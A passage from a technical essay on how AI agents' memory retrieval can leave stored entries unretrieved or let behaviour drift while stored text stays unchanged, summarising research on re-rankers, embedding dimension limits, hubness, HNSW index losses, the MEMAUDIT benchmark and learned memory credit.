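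- "Never ask": 0.7 × 0.95 − 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.45
- Backups: 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0 = 0.49

The backup note ranks ahead of "Never ask", and a few more notes like it could push "Never ask" out of the results. The model would then receive one of two conflicting instructions with no sign that the other existed. The effect should usually be weaker with real snippets, because they contain other text that lowers the overlap. Leaving out one instruction may even help when both are in dated notes, since the age penalty tends to rank the newer one first, which is often the one the user wants, but the model loses the chance to detect the conflict and ask the user about it.

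With the numbers above, MMR would not penalize repetitive notes about invoices enough to put the approval rule ahead of them. As of March, according to *OpenClaw Memory System Research*, the software rescaled relevance to run from 0 to 1 before applying MMR. A fresh note at 0.45 would become 1 if it led the list, and the old rule at 0.20 would become at most 0.44. Even an exact copy of the fresh note would then score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40, while the rule would score at most 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.31, so the agent would get the same note twice before it got the rule.

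MMR leaves the scores unchanged, so a returned item can have a lower score than one that was left out. Its place depends on which items the software picked before it. The August release turned this reordering on by default, so here too the same notes and query could produce a different selection after an update.

### A model that reads the query and entry together

All of these adjustments are fixed rules that anyone with the index and the settings can recompute. OpenClaw's built-in search has no trained re-ranker, but other memory systems pass the candidates to a second model that reads the query and an entry together and scores the pair. An embedding model encodes the rule about Dana without the query, whereas a re-ranker also receives "Henderson quote" and could infer that a quote to a customer is a price. Models that read both texts together had a similar advantage in the negation tests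 described earlier.

Feng, Ding and Fan (2026), in *The Retriever Should Remember*, measured how re-ranking affects agent memory. For each question in the long-dialogue benchmark LoCoMo, they selected 200 candidate memories by embedding similarity. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, then scored each candidate's relevance from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini answered the question using the top 10 or 20 candidates, and separately graded the answers.

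Re-ranking raised accuracy from 82.21% to 91.62% with ten memories in the context, and from 87.08% to 92.40% with twenty. Ten re-ranked memories therefore worked better than twenty chosen by similarity alone. With ten memories, the gain was largest for questions that required combining several memories (77.30% to 90.43%) and smallest for questions about time (81.31% to 85.67%).

These are large improvements, but LoCoMo's questions are about past conversations. They do not test whether a re-ranker can identify a stored rule that applies to a new task, which is what the agent needs before it sends the quote. A model prompted to score "relevance" might well score another note about Henderson high and a general rule about prices low. How the prompt defines relevance could matter as much as how well the model interprets both texts.

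Re-rankers also require many model calls. Scoring every candidate took 307,982 calls for about 1,540 questions. Much of the paper is about reducing that number by saving scores and reusing them for later queries.

The computation required is one reason to re-rank only a limited pool of entries, and a re-ranker cannot return an entry that the first search left out of that pool. In the earlier example of a store with 2,190 chunks, a pool of 200 covers about 9%. It would include the remark about salsa lessons that one embedding model ranked 39th, but not a rule ranked 300th, even if the rule clearly applied.

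Fixed adjustments for age, importance and variety also apply only to memories already in the candidate pool, so the size of the pool affects them too. OpenClaw's settings in July implied a pool of 24, four times the number of results. By November, each of its two searches requested 200 candidates. If both searches ranked an important rule 30th, the adjustments could have moved it up under the November settings but not under the July ones.

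### How stable a re-ranker is

A language model's scores are less predictable than a formula's. Feng and colleagues warn that they can be "noisy, miscalibrated, and prompt-sensitive", meaning that scores may vary for no good reason, a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing from one query to the next, and rewording the instructions may change the results. The researchers list these problems as limitations but do not measure how often they change which memories the agent receives.

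Their results show why answer accuracy is a poor guide to how stable a re-ranker is. For the first ten questions in each conversation, 100 in total, their lower-compute method also scored all 200 candidates, so it ranked memories in the same way as full re-ranking. Yet full re-ranking got 85% of the answers right, and two versions of the lower-compute method got 86% and 88%. The researchers attribute small differences like these partly to generating and grading the answers separately for each method. Accuracy on a set this small could therefore change by a few points without any change in the ranking. The ranking could also change without affecting accuracy, because an agent can often give the same answer from different memories. To measure stability, researchers would have to compare the lists of selected entries directly.

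The order of the candidates matters only in some designs. Feng and colleagues score each memory in a separate call, so shuffling the candidates does not change what the model reads when it scores each one. Other re-rankers put many candidates into a single prompt and have the model sort them. The original order is then part of the input, and changing it may change the ranking. A small change in the first search could therefore affect the final selection even if the search returned the same candidates.

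An auditor can calculate exactly how changing the half-life from 30 days to 60 will affect a dated note. But if an operator rewords a re-ranker's instructions or replaces its model, the auditor has to rerun the searches and compare the results.

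## Can an entry be in the store and never surface?

A re-ranker cannot recover an entry that the first search leaves out, so in the worst case, every search leaves out a stored rule and it never surfaces.

Under cosine similarity, every entry can in principle rank first for some query vector, or tie with an exact duplicate. This is because an entry scores 1, the highest possible score, against a query vector that points in its own direction. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey, describes "hidden documents" that cannot be the nearest match for any query. This can happen in systems that multiply vectors without dividing by their lengths, because an entry with a short vector can score below some longer vector for every query.

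An agent searches with words, and it may never write a query whose embedding is close to a particular entry's. It may also need two entries together when no single search can return both, and some indexes lose entries altogether.

### Combinations that no query can return

When embeddings have only two numbers, it can be impossible to retrieve a particular pair of entries together. For example, four entries could sit at the points of a compass: north at (0, 1), east at (1, 0), south at (0, −1) and west at (−1, 0). A query pointing north-east returns north and east as its top two. No query returns north and south, because south's score is always the negative of north's, and at least one of the other two entries scores higher than the lower of them. If north were a rule and south its exception, a search that returns two entries could find either one but never both. Adding a third number to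 each embedding solves the problem, because four entries at the corners of a triangular pyramid can be returned in any pair.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower limit on how many numbers, or dimensions, an embedding needs before every combination is possible. Suppose a store has n entries and a search returns k of them. There are C(n, k) different sets of k entries. For each set, the researchers require a query vector that scores every member at least 2γ higher than every other entry. The margin γ leaves room for noise. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

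d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof shows that queries for different sets must be some distance apart, and then counts how many fit in the available space. Take two sets, X and Y, with an entry i that is only in X and an entry j that is only in Y. The query for X scores i at least 2γ above j, and the query for Y scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two conditions gives

(query for X − query for Y) · (vector i − vector j) ≥ 4γ

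All the vectors have length 1, so the difference between i and j has length at most 2. The two queries are therefore at least 2γ apart. This means that balls of radius γ around the query vectors do not overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the large ball can hold at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones. Each set has its own ball, so C(n, k) cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)^d. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

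A search that returns five of 1,000 entries has about 8.25 trillion possible result sets. With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical of real models, the bound is 29.74 / 2.40 = 12.4, so the embedding needs at least 13 dimensions. For a search that returns ten chunks from the year-old store of 2,190, it needs at least 26. MiniLM, the small model mentioned earlier, has 384, so the theorem gives no reason to think that an ordinary agent's memory is too large for its embeddings.

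The bound is a minimum, and the real requirement is higher. Weller and colleagues also let an optimizer place the vectors freely, with no text involved, and looked for the point where it could no longer make every pair of documents returnable. For 100 documents the bound is 4 dimensions, but the optimizer needed more than 18. If the same factor applied to the store of 1,000 entries, which nobody has shown, that store would need about 60 dimensions. Extrapolating from small cases, the researchers estimate that 512 dimensions are enough for every pair among about 500,000 documents, and 3,072 for every pair among 107 million.

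### How much depends on the margin

Later work shows that the required gap in scores matters more than the size of the store. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, found that if the gap can be arbitrarily small, the number of dimensions needed depends on k, the number of entries returned, and not on the number stored. According to Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough, so a search that returns five entries needs at most 11. This is not much help in practice, because for 1,000 entries the known construction guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻³³, far too small for the precision with which computers store embeddings.

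The more useful result from Bangachev and colleagues concerns large gaps. The largest possible gap, or margin, is about 1/(2√k), and an embedding can nearly reach it with a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(n/k). The logarithm grows slowly, so a store can become thousands of times larger without needing much longer embeddings. They suggest this explains why embeddings with around 1,000 dimensions work for collections of billions of items.

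Wang and colleagues derive a matching ceiling on the gap. In a large store, it cannot exceed about 1/√k in any number of dimensions, where k is the number of results returned. For five results the ceiling is 0.45, so the gap of 0.2 in the calculation above is achievable. For 100 results the ceiling is 0.1, so a gap of 0.2 is impossible. This changes how to read the most alarming figures from Weller and colleagues, such as a minimum of 3,296 dimensions to return any 1,000 documents out of a million. For 1,000 results, no embedding of any length could provide a gap of 0.2. For an agent that retrieves 5 to 20 entries, that gap is still below the ceiling.

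In a small store, the number of embedding dimensions also need not prevent any entry, or any set of entries, from coming first. The example store has 2,190 chunks, and an embedding from text-embedding-3-large has 3,072 numbers, so finding a query vector that produces given scores means solving 2,190 linear equations with 3,072 unknowns. Unless some chunk's vector is an exact linear combination of others, a solution exists for every possible ranking of the chunks, though the score gaps between near-identical chunks might be tiny.

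### A simple task that embedding models fail

Real embedding models do much worse than these results allow. Weller and colleagues showed this with a dataset called LIMIT. Each document lists fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes. Each question is about one of those things, such as "Who likes apples?", and exactly two documents answer it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions for a set of 46 documents, so that almost every pair of those documents is the answer to a question. They then added nearly 50,000 documents that answer none of the questions.

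The measure was recall@100, the share of correct documents that appear in the first 100 results. No model that gives each text a single embedding reached 20%. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a summary of the work, lists 19% for Promptriever, 16% for GritLM and about 10% for Google's Gemini Embeddings. ModernColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every token, reached 65%, and BM25 keyword search reached nearly 90%.

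Even with the 50,000 extra documents removed and only 46 left, the best single-vector model put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. E5-Mistral found 85% of them when allowed to return 20 documents, but picking 20 of the 46 at random would find 43% on average.

Keyword search did well because the question and the answer shared a word. When the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", the score of BM25, a keyword search method, fell by more than 89% on the small version, while a Qwen3 embedding model's score fell by 38.9%. OpenClaw's combined search should therefore handle the original questions better than embeddings alone, though the merged score might still rank other notes higher.

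LIMIT's documents resemble some of the notes an agent keeps. For example, a customer profile might list thirty preferences in one chunk, and a user might ask which customers want paper invoices. The other preferences would dilute the relevant one, as unrelated sentences do in any long entry. The earlier tests of direct questions gave much better results, but they asked about facts from a single user's history, many of which stood out from the surrounding conversation.

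Weller and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions in one prompt. It answered every question correctly, so the information was easy to use once the model had the text.

### Dimensions are not why the models fail

Weller and colleagues use LIMIT to illustrate how the number of dimensions in an embedding limits retrieval. Longer embeddings generally scored higher. On the 46 documents, E5-Mistral's recall in the top two rose from 7.9% with 32 numbers to 29.5% with all 4,096, although cutting a model's embeddings short can also damage them in other ways.

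Their other results suggest that the number of dimensions is not the main problem. The optimizer could successfully place vectors for the 46 documents in only 12 dimensions. When the researchers trained an embedding model on the test questions, it reached 98.4% recall in the top ten with 32-dimensional embeddings. When they trained it on similar questions about other items, its best score was 2.8%. Short embeddings could represent the answers, but the model did not learn a rule that worked for new questions.

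Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested this explanation on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document vectors fixed and estimated how good the results could be with the best possible vector for each query. To do this, they optimized each query vector to rank the known correct documents above all the others. They then compared the results with those from the vectors that real models produce from the query text.

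On nearly all the datasets, the optimized query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents, even for DistilBERT, a small and fairly old model. The models' own query vectors rarely retrieved more than half, and often less than a quarter. Returning 100 documents improved their results, but not to the level of the optimized vectors.

Extra training mostly taught the models to memorize. On BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions that often share few words with their answers, a trained Qwen3 model found 98.2% of the correct documents for questions it had seen in training but 24.5% for new ones. On LIMIT, it learned the training questions perfectly but scored 6.8% on new ones, even though every correct document had also appeared in training. ModernColBERT, trained on the same data, scored 99.8%. It compares individual tokens, so it can directly match "apples" in the question with "apples"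 in a document.

Optimizing the vectors requires knowing the answer, so their success proves only that a suitable vector exists. That is a fairly weak requirement with hundreds of dimensions and a handful of correct documents. Wikum and colleagues also acknowledge that a different training method might produce better query vectors. Still, two earlier groups had concluded that the number of dimensions is not what makes LIMIT hard, and these results extend that finding to more realistic collections.

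The researchers also proved that a good query encoder can exist and still be very hard to learn. In their task, each part of the correct query vector depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from a hidden list. Changing "insulated" to "lightweight" in a search for a waterproof jacket can move the right answer to a distant part of the space. A small neural network can represent the perfect encoder, but a learner that uses only averages over its training data needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the vocabulary. Under some conditions, common forms of neural network training have this limitation. The task is contrived, and an algorithm that examines individual examples can solve it quickly, so the proof establishes that the difficulty is possible, but not that it explains real failures.

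Theory also supports keeping several vectors per text. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (*Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, 2026) constructed tasks in which a single embedding must be exponentially large to rank every relevant document above the rest, but a set of vectors can be of moderate size. On their benchmark, ANDOR, further training improved multi-vector models substantially but single-vector models only slightly. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) examines the same question for approximating scores.

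For an agent's memory, the practical obstacle is therefore turning words into the right query vector. Some query vector would retrieve the rule about Dana, but the words "Henderson quote" do not produce one, and longer embeddings would not necessarily change that. Such misses may follow a pattern, as *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that simple probes can predict which items off-the-shelf retrievers will miss.

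### Entries near everything and entries near nothing

Some entries may rank well for many unrelated queries and push others out of the results. In a set of vectors, an item that appears unusually often among other items' nearest neighbours is called a hub, and one that never appears among them is an antihub. *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) attributes the effect to the vectors having many dimensions, and notes that it has caused odd recommendations in music software.

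N(x) is the number of top-k lists in which item x appears. Each list has only k places, so when some items appear more often, fewer places are left for the rest. With 1,000 entries, 1,000 queries and five results per query, there are 5,000 places, or five per entry on average. If 20 entries are hubs that each appear in 200 lists, they take 4,000 of those places. The other 980 entries share the remaining 1,000, about one each on average, and many of them would probably get none.

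Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, use the skewness of these counts as their measure of hubness:

skewness = average of (N(x) − μ)³ / σ³

Here μ is the mean count and σ is the standard deviation. The result is close to zero when the counts are spread evenly around the mean, and large when a few items have very high counts.

How far this affects text embeddings is uncertain. In *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, Lopez Fune (2026) generated 500 random points in spaces of 2 to 10,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, hubs became more dominant, the scores of competing items moved closer together, and small disturbances changed more of the results. But the points did not come from a real embedding model, which is trained to place related texts together, so real stores may behave better.

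Munyampirwa and colleagues counted how often a search program passed through each vector on its way to the results. When the program measured straight-line distance, the counts became more skewed as dimensions increased. With cosine, they found no dramatic skew, even at 1,024 and 1,536 dimensions. This is reassuring because agent memories usually use cosine. However, a vector can be visited often during the search without often appearing in the final results.

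Hubs can still occur with cosine similarity. Lopez Fune notes that the vectors from real models often lean in a shared direction, and an entry close to that direction would score fairly well against almost any query. In an agent's store, a vague note such as "Discussed next steps with the client and agreed to follow up" might behave this way, though nobody seems to have measured whether such notes do. Local scaling, one method for reducing the effect, adjusts each distance for how crowded the surrounding area is.

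An antihub can still be retrieved. The standard count uses the stored items as queries, so an antihub is an entry that is not close to any other entry. If an agent's store is all about software and one note records the user's nut allergy, that note could easily be an antihub, but a search for "allergy" would still find it. Its isolation matters when the agent searches for something else, such as a macaron recipe, because entries that are a little closer to queries in general can outrank it.

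### Entries that the index loses

The searches described so far compare the query with every stored vector. Very large collections often use an approximate index instead, which checks only some of the vectors. A popular design, HNSW, links each vector to a limited number of others. A search starts at a fixed entry point, follows the links towards vectors closer to the query, and stops when it can't find anything closer.

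A vector that no other vector links to is unreachable in such an index, unless it is the entry point. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, showed how updates create these vectors. Suppose the only link to vector v comes from vector d. When someone deletes d and the software reuses its slot for a new item, the software chooses new links for d's neighbours, but those links might not include one to v. The store still holds v's text and its unchanged embedding, but a search can no longer reach them.

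The researchers repeatedly deleted vectors and put them back. After 200 rounds, about 3% to 4% of the vectors in the Gist dataset were unreachable, as were 2% to 3% of those in a set built from ImageNet. In their random test, each round replaced 10,000 vectors, so 200 rounds replaced each of Gist's one million vectors about twice on average. In a third dataset, Sift, 3% to 4% of the vectors were unreachable after about 3,000 rounds that each replaced 5% of the vectors, and the search's accuracy fell by about three points. Setting the search to examine more candidates did not help, because no links led to the unreachable vectors.

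The percentages come from image data, so they may not carry over to text. But the mechanism does not depend on what the vectors represent, and agents can cause many updates. As described earlier, adding one line at the top of a memory file changes every chunk in it, so a single edit can lead the software to delete and replace hundreds of vectors.

A small store can avoid the problem with an exact search, which checks every vector and so doesn't depend on links. Comparing a query with 2,190 chunks of 3,072 numbers each takes about 6.7 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. For larger stores, rebuilding the index restores the links but takes time and may interrupt the service. Xiao and colleagues propose a better way to repair links after a deletion, and a second index for vectors that can no longer be reached through the main one.

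An overseer cannot tell from the stored text whether an agent uses exact or approximate search. For a memory of a few thousand chunks, exact search takes so little compute that there is little reason to accept the risk of an approximate search missing an entry.

### Reading the whole store and reading through its search

The most direct way to measure the gap is to look for the same facts twice, once in the whole store and once in what a search returns. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 simulated users. A language model played each user from a hidden profile of 31 facts, 1,550 in total, covering skills, knowledge, past events, self-image and preferences about how an assistant should help. An agent helped each user with 31 tasks and saved what it learned. Each task gave the user a natural opportunity to reveal one fact without being asked about it. In one task, the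 user wanted help deciding whether to pay off a loan early, and their replies showed how cautious they were with money.

Afterwards, a language model tried to reconstruct each fact from the agent's memory twice, once with the entire store and once with only the five items that the memory system's own search returned for a fixed query about that fact. A separate model scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged the scores within each of the five categories and then across them, so that the largest category did not dominate. They also counted a fact as recovered if it scored at least 0.75.

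The study compared several ways of storing memories. A-Mem has a language model write notes and link related ones, Mem0 extracts and merges individual facts, and a simple baseline saves the transcript of every turn.

| Memory system | Score, whole store | Score, top five | Facts recovered, whole store | Facts recovered, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 0.611 | 0.540 | 950 | 769 |
| Raw transcripts | 0.624 | 0.503 | 982 | 682 |
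| Mem0 | 0.613 | 0.473 | 961 | 628 |

Reading the whole Mem0 store would have turned up 333 more facts than its search returned, more than a fifth of the total. The difference was 300 for the transcripts and 181 for A-Mem. Some facts were missed because the user never revealed them. Among the facts that the judging model classified as revealed, limiting access to the top five search results lowered the recovery rate by 8 to 18 percentage points.

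The order of the systems also changed, with raw transcripts scoring highest when the model read everything and A-Mem scoring highest when it read only search results. The whole-store scores are too close to rank the systems with confidence, since Ma and colleagues found that differences below 0.03 could reverse with another judge. It is safer to conclude that the three stores contained about the same amount of information, but that search could retrieve more of it from some than from others. A person comparing the stores by reading them would have seen little reason to prefer A-Mem.

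Mem0 may have done worst partly because its search returned the least text. Five Mem0 items contain about 1,000 characters in total, compared with about 2,100 for A-Mem and 3,400 for the transcripts. Length cannot explain why A-Mem beat the transcripts, however. Ma and colleagues suggest that A-Mem's rewritten notes state facts in a form that is easier to find.

The losses varied by kind of fact. Mem0's score fell only from 0.765 to 0.736 for preferences about the assistant's help, but from 0.423 to 0.242 for past events and from 0.451 to 0.297 for the transcripts. Users often state preferences outright, whereas an event may come up once, in words specific to one task, and its importance may depend on what it led to. Events were also the hardest to reconstruct even from the whole store, so the search made an existing weakness worse.

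None of this showed in the agents' task completion rate, which was above 99.8% with every memory system and also with no memory. The researchers then used a separate test, PersonaGym, to check whether the retrieved memories helped a model answer as a particular user would. The systems ranked in the same order as in the top-five column, but their overall scores were all between 4.099 and 4.128, compared with 3.882 with no memory. The test is therefore stronger evidence that retrieved memories help than that one system is better than another.

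A fourth system, Mem-T, uses a model trained to manage its own memory. It saved an average of 471 items per user, or about 480,000 characters. The reading model could not take in that much text at once, and the whole-store score was only 0.130, compared with 0.465 for the top five. The researchers treat the low score as a warning about auditing and do not compare it with the others. Every item was still readable, but an overseer who had a language model read the whole store in one pass would have learned less than from the top five search results.

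The benchmark has limits. Its simulated users may reveal facts more neatly than real people do. Language models did both the reconstruction and the scoring, although people who checked a sample of 86 cases agreed with the model in 71 of them on whether the user had revealed a fact. A model reading a long store can also overlook facts, so the whole-store scores probably understate how much the store contains.

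The difference is not a reliable count of entries that never surface, mainly because the queries were fixed. The researchers ran one search for each fact, and different wording might have retrieved an entry that the search missed. A working agent could find more entries by searching again with more specific terms. It could also find fewer, because each query was about the fact the researchers wanted to find, and an agent in the middle of a task may have no reason to search for that fact.

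## Can behaviour drift while the stored text stays the same?

The tests so far examined a store at one moment. Over months of use, an entry can become easier or harder to retrieve even if nobody edits it, and the agent may then act differently.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, describe an agent with memory by a formula that shows how this can happen. In simplified form, with the model receiving one memory at a time, it is

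P(action) = Σ P(search returns m) × P(model takes the action, given m)

where the sum runs over all stored memories m. The second factor depends on the model and the text. The first depends on retrieval, and it can change on its own.

The purchasing agent has instructions to find reliable suppliers, and its store contains two notes, "Check a supplier's delivery record before ordering" and "The cheapest quote has worked out well so far." Suppose the model picks the cheapest supplier 20% of the time when it receives the first note and 90% of the time when it receives the second. If the search returns the first note for 70% of orders and the second for the rest, the agent picks the cheapest supplier for 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 41% of orders. If the search returns the first note for only 20% of orders, the figure rises to 76%, even though the notes and the model are the same.

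### New notes crowd out old ones

Any new note on a topic might outrank an old rule about it. Someone who compares versions of the files will see the new notes, but each may be harmless, and the text of the rule will be unchanged.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (*The Interference Gap*, 2026) measured this with only a few competing facts. They stored facts about named people, searched for a name, and checked whether the intended fact came first. DPR, an embedding-based retriever, ranked it first 94.1% of the time when the store held one fact about that person, 76.3% with two, 58.2% with four and 44.7% with eight. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because a name alone isn't enough to identify which of eight facts the searcher wants. But agents do search this way, and a search for "Henderson" has the same problem.

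For larger collections, Ashrafi and Roth (2026), in *The Crowded Embedding Space*, give a mathematical model. It assumes that each query has exactly one correct document, at a known distance from the query, and that the other documents lie scattered independently at random, with roughly constant density nearby. A search for the single nearest document fails if any competitor is closer to the query than the correct one. If λ is the density of competitors and V is the volume of the region closer than the correct document, that region contains λV competitors on average, and

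P(success) ≈ exp(−λV)

With an average of one competitor in the region, the search succeeds 37% of the time. With three, it succeeds 5% of the time.

Ashrafi and Roth then consider a rare topic that sits close to a common one, and a search that keeps the L nearest documents. The rare documents start to disappear from the results when the number of common ones passes

N = L / I

where I is the share of common documents that fall closer to the query than the right answer does. (They use the smallest such share across all queries on the rare topic, so that above the threshold every one of those queries is in trouble.)

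For example, a search might return ten notes, with 1% of the agent's notes on routine orders landing closer to the query than the delivery-record rule. The threshold is then 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 routine notes. Under the model's assumptions, the rule has a 97% chance of making the top ten with 500 routine notes, 46% with 1,000, and 0.5% with 2,000. An agent could therefore follow the rule for a long time and then stop retrieving it fairly quickly.

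The researchers tested this by adding competitors to real collections while leaving the rare documents unchanged. For duplicate questions from Quora, the search ranked the matching question first almost every time until there were about 25,000 competitors, and the rate fell below 60% only at about 200,000. Results were much worse for film noir plots. With about 2,000 action, thriller and crime plots in the collection, the nearest neighbour of a noir plot was another noir plot less than 20% of the time.

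An agent's store is more likely to hold thousands of chunks than hundreds of thousands, so the Quora result is reassuring about direct questions. The film result is less reassuring, because the link between a rule and a task on a different subject may be more like a shared style than a duplicate question. However, both experiments used general document collections, and the assumption of one correct document is pessimistic for an agent that has saved the same rule several times. Ashrafi and Roth suggest filtering by label before the search, which for an agent could mean ranking rules only against other rules.

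### Being retrieved can make an entry easier to retrieve

In some systems, past searches affect later ones directly. The best-known example is the simulated town that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini used to argue for readable agents. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, ranked each character's memories by

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the cosine similarity to the query. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 the language model gives when the character saves the memory. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six days. The software rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and weights them equally. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based agent memories still use this scheme.

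OpenClaw's age penalty counts from the date of the note, so retrieving a note does not reduce the penalty. The formula from Park and colleagues counts age from the last retrieval instead.

Suppose the purchasing agent saves its two notes in the same hour, both with an importance of 0.60, and searches once a day with room for only one of them. For a query about prices, the cheapest-quote note has a relevance of 0.75 and the delivery-record note 0.70. For a general query about orders, these scores are reversed. The first query is about prices, and all the later ones are general. Each cell is the sum of importance, relevance and recency. Suppose also that the store contains very new and very old memories, so that rescaling barely changes recency.

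| Day | Query | Delivery-record note | Cheapest-quote note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prices | 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.89 = 2.19 | 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.89 = 2.24 |
| 2 | General | 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.79 = 2.14 | 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.89 = 2.19 |
| 3 | General | 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.70 = 2.05 | 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.89 = 2.19 |
| 7 | General | 0.60 + 0.75 + 0.43 = 1.78 | 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.89 = 2.19 |

The cheapest-quote note ranks first every day, although the delivery-record note is the better match from day 2 onwards. By day 5, even a query with a relevance of 1 to the delivery-record note would not retrieve it if the other note still scored 0.70. If the first query had been general, the delivery-record note would have ranked first and stayed there. Two agents with the same notes, model and settings could therefore choose suppliers differently for weeks because of one early search.

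The loop is weaker in practice because searches usually return several entries. Park and colleagues included as many top-ranked memories as fitted in the context, so both notes would often have reached the model. The loop matters most for entries ranked near the cutoff. Park and colleagues' software also stores the time each memory was last retrieved, so an auditor could recalculate the scores, but not from the text of the notes alone.

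### Credit stored outside the text

Some systems from 2026 learn from experience which memories to rank highly. MemRL does this by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards, while the weights of the language model stay fixed. Each memory has a Q-value, an estimate of the reward the agent earns when it uses that memory. After a task with reward r, the software updates every memory that it delivered:

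new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. If α is 0.2 and a memory starts at 0.5, three successes in a row (r = 1) raise its Q-value to 0.74, and three failures (r = 0) lower it to 0.26. For the next task, the software collects candidates by cosine similarity, puts similarity and Q-values on a common scale, and ranks the candidates by

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

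Zhang and colleagues tested MemRL on coding problems, household navigation, operating-system tasks and difficult exam questions. On average, the share of tasks it solved at least once was 3.8% higher than the strongest competing system's. On new tasks, with the memory bank frozen, its lead was 2.8%. The bank also gained new text during training, so these results do not isolate the effect of the Q-values. But the researchers describe the retrieval rule as the part of the agent that learns, so someone who reads only the saved experiences will miss what it has learned.

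Other systems use similar numbers. *RetroAgent* (2026) ranks lessons partly by a utility score that starts at 0.5. In *MemQ* (2026), a memory created from a task starts with the average Q-value of the memories the agent retrieved for that task, so it can have an advantage before the agent has used it.

A high value does not prove that a memory helped. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, describe a "memory-reward trap", which arises because all the memories delivered for a task share its reward. Imagine a note that makes no difference, so that the agent succeeds on 60% of comparable tasks with or without it. If the software mostly delivers this note alongside a good set of instructions, and the agent succeeds on 90% of those tasks, the note's Q-value will approach 0.9. Yang and colleagues show that the expected squared error in estimating the success rate with the note is

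bias² + variance / n

where n is the number of times the software has delivered it. The bias here is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. More feedback shrinks the second term but leaves the first at 0.09. Making the agent try neglected memories more often did not solve the problem either. In their experiments, this spread the feedback more widely but lowered task performance.

MEMOIR, the system from Anand and colleagues, keeps a credit value between 0 and 1 for each memory. After each answer, a retrieved memory gains credit according to the share of its words that appear in the answer, and memories that ranked higher gain more. Full credit roughly doubles how much cosine similarity contributes to the score. A memory with a similarity of 0.5 and full credit would contribute about 1.0, more than an uncredited memory with a similarity of 0.8.

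Credit in MEMOIR never decays. The researchers tried decay, but it suppressed facts that had gone unused for many sessions, which lowered recall by 4.60 to 5.92 percentage points on questions that needed several facts. Permanent credit creates a feedback loop, since a memory has to be retrieved to earn any, so they add a bonus for rarely retrieved memories. Without the bonus, learned credit raised the share of supporting memories in the top five by 0.42 points, which was not statistically significant. With the bonus, and with credit given only for answers in which the model was confident, the gain was 1.50 points over a baseline of 58.82%. Anand and colleagues warn that the system may still reinforce irrelevant memories when the model is confidently wrong.

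The lower-compute re-ranker from Feng and colleagues, which they call experience-amortized re-ranking, learns without rewards. It saves past relevance scores in a table with a row for each memory and a column for each query, and fills the gaps with

estimated score = overall average + memory's tendency + query's tendency + match between the two

After the first 40 questions in a conversation, the language model scores only 35 of the 200 candidates and the software estimates the rest. A memory that did well on earlier queries can therefore rank highly for a new query even though no model has read the two together. With ten memories in the context, this method raised accuracy from 82.21% to 88.83%, using about a quarter of the model calls that full re-ranking needs. Feng and colleagues also propose using the estimates to bring back memories that the first search left out, but they did not test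 this.

They call the table "retrieval memory" to distinguish it from the content of the store. An overseer with access to the table can read a credit value far more easily than an embedding. However, the value summarizes how past searches or tasks went, and the memory may not have deserved that credit.

### Replacing the embedding model

A developer who changes the embedding model has to recompute every vector, because vectors from different models are not comparable. The new vectors can change the order of the results for every query.

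*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) compares the top 50 results from three pairs of embedding models, using the same documents and 100 queries. Agreement was low on average and varied a lot between queries. For some queries, the two lists had a rank-biased overlap (1 for identical rankings) of only about 0.2. Both lists could still include the document that answers the question, so low overlap does not mean that either model failed. But an agent acts on everything it receives, and the rest of the list may contain a rule or an old preference.

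Changing a setting can have a similar effect, as when OpenClaw began applying its age penalty by default. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) recommends testing a system by swapping the embedding model and changing the number of results, on the grounds that a robust system should work with either model. It also notes that the same kind of change to the number of results can cause a fault in one context and fix one in another.

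A replacement happens on a known date, so a developer can run the same queries before and after it. Crowding and learned credit change the ranking a little with each task, so it is harder to decide when to check.

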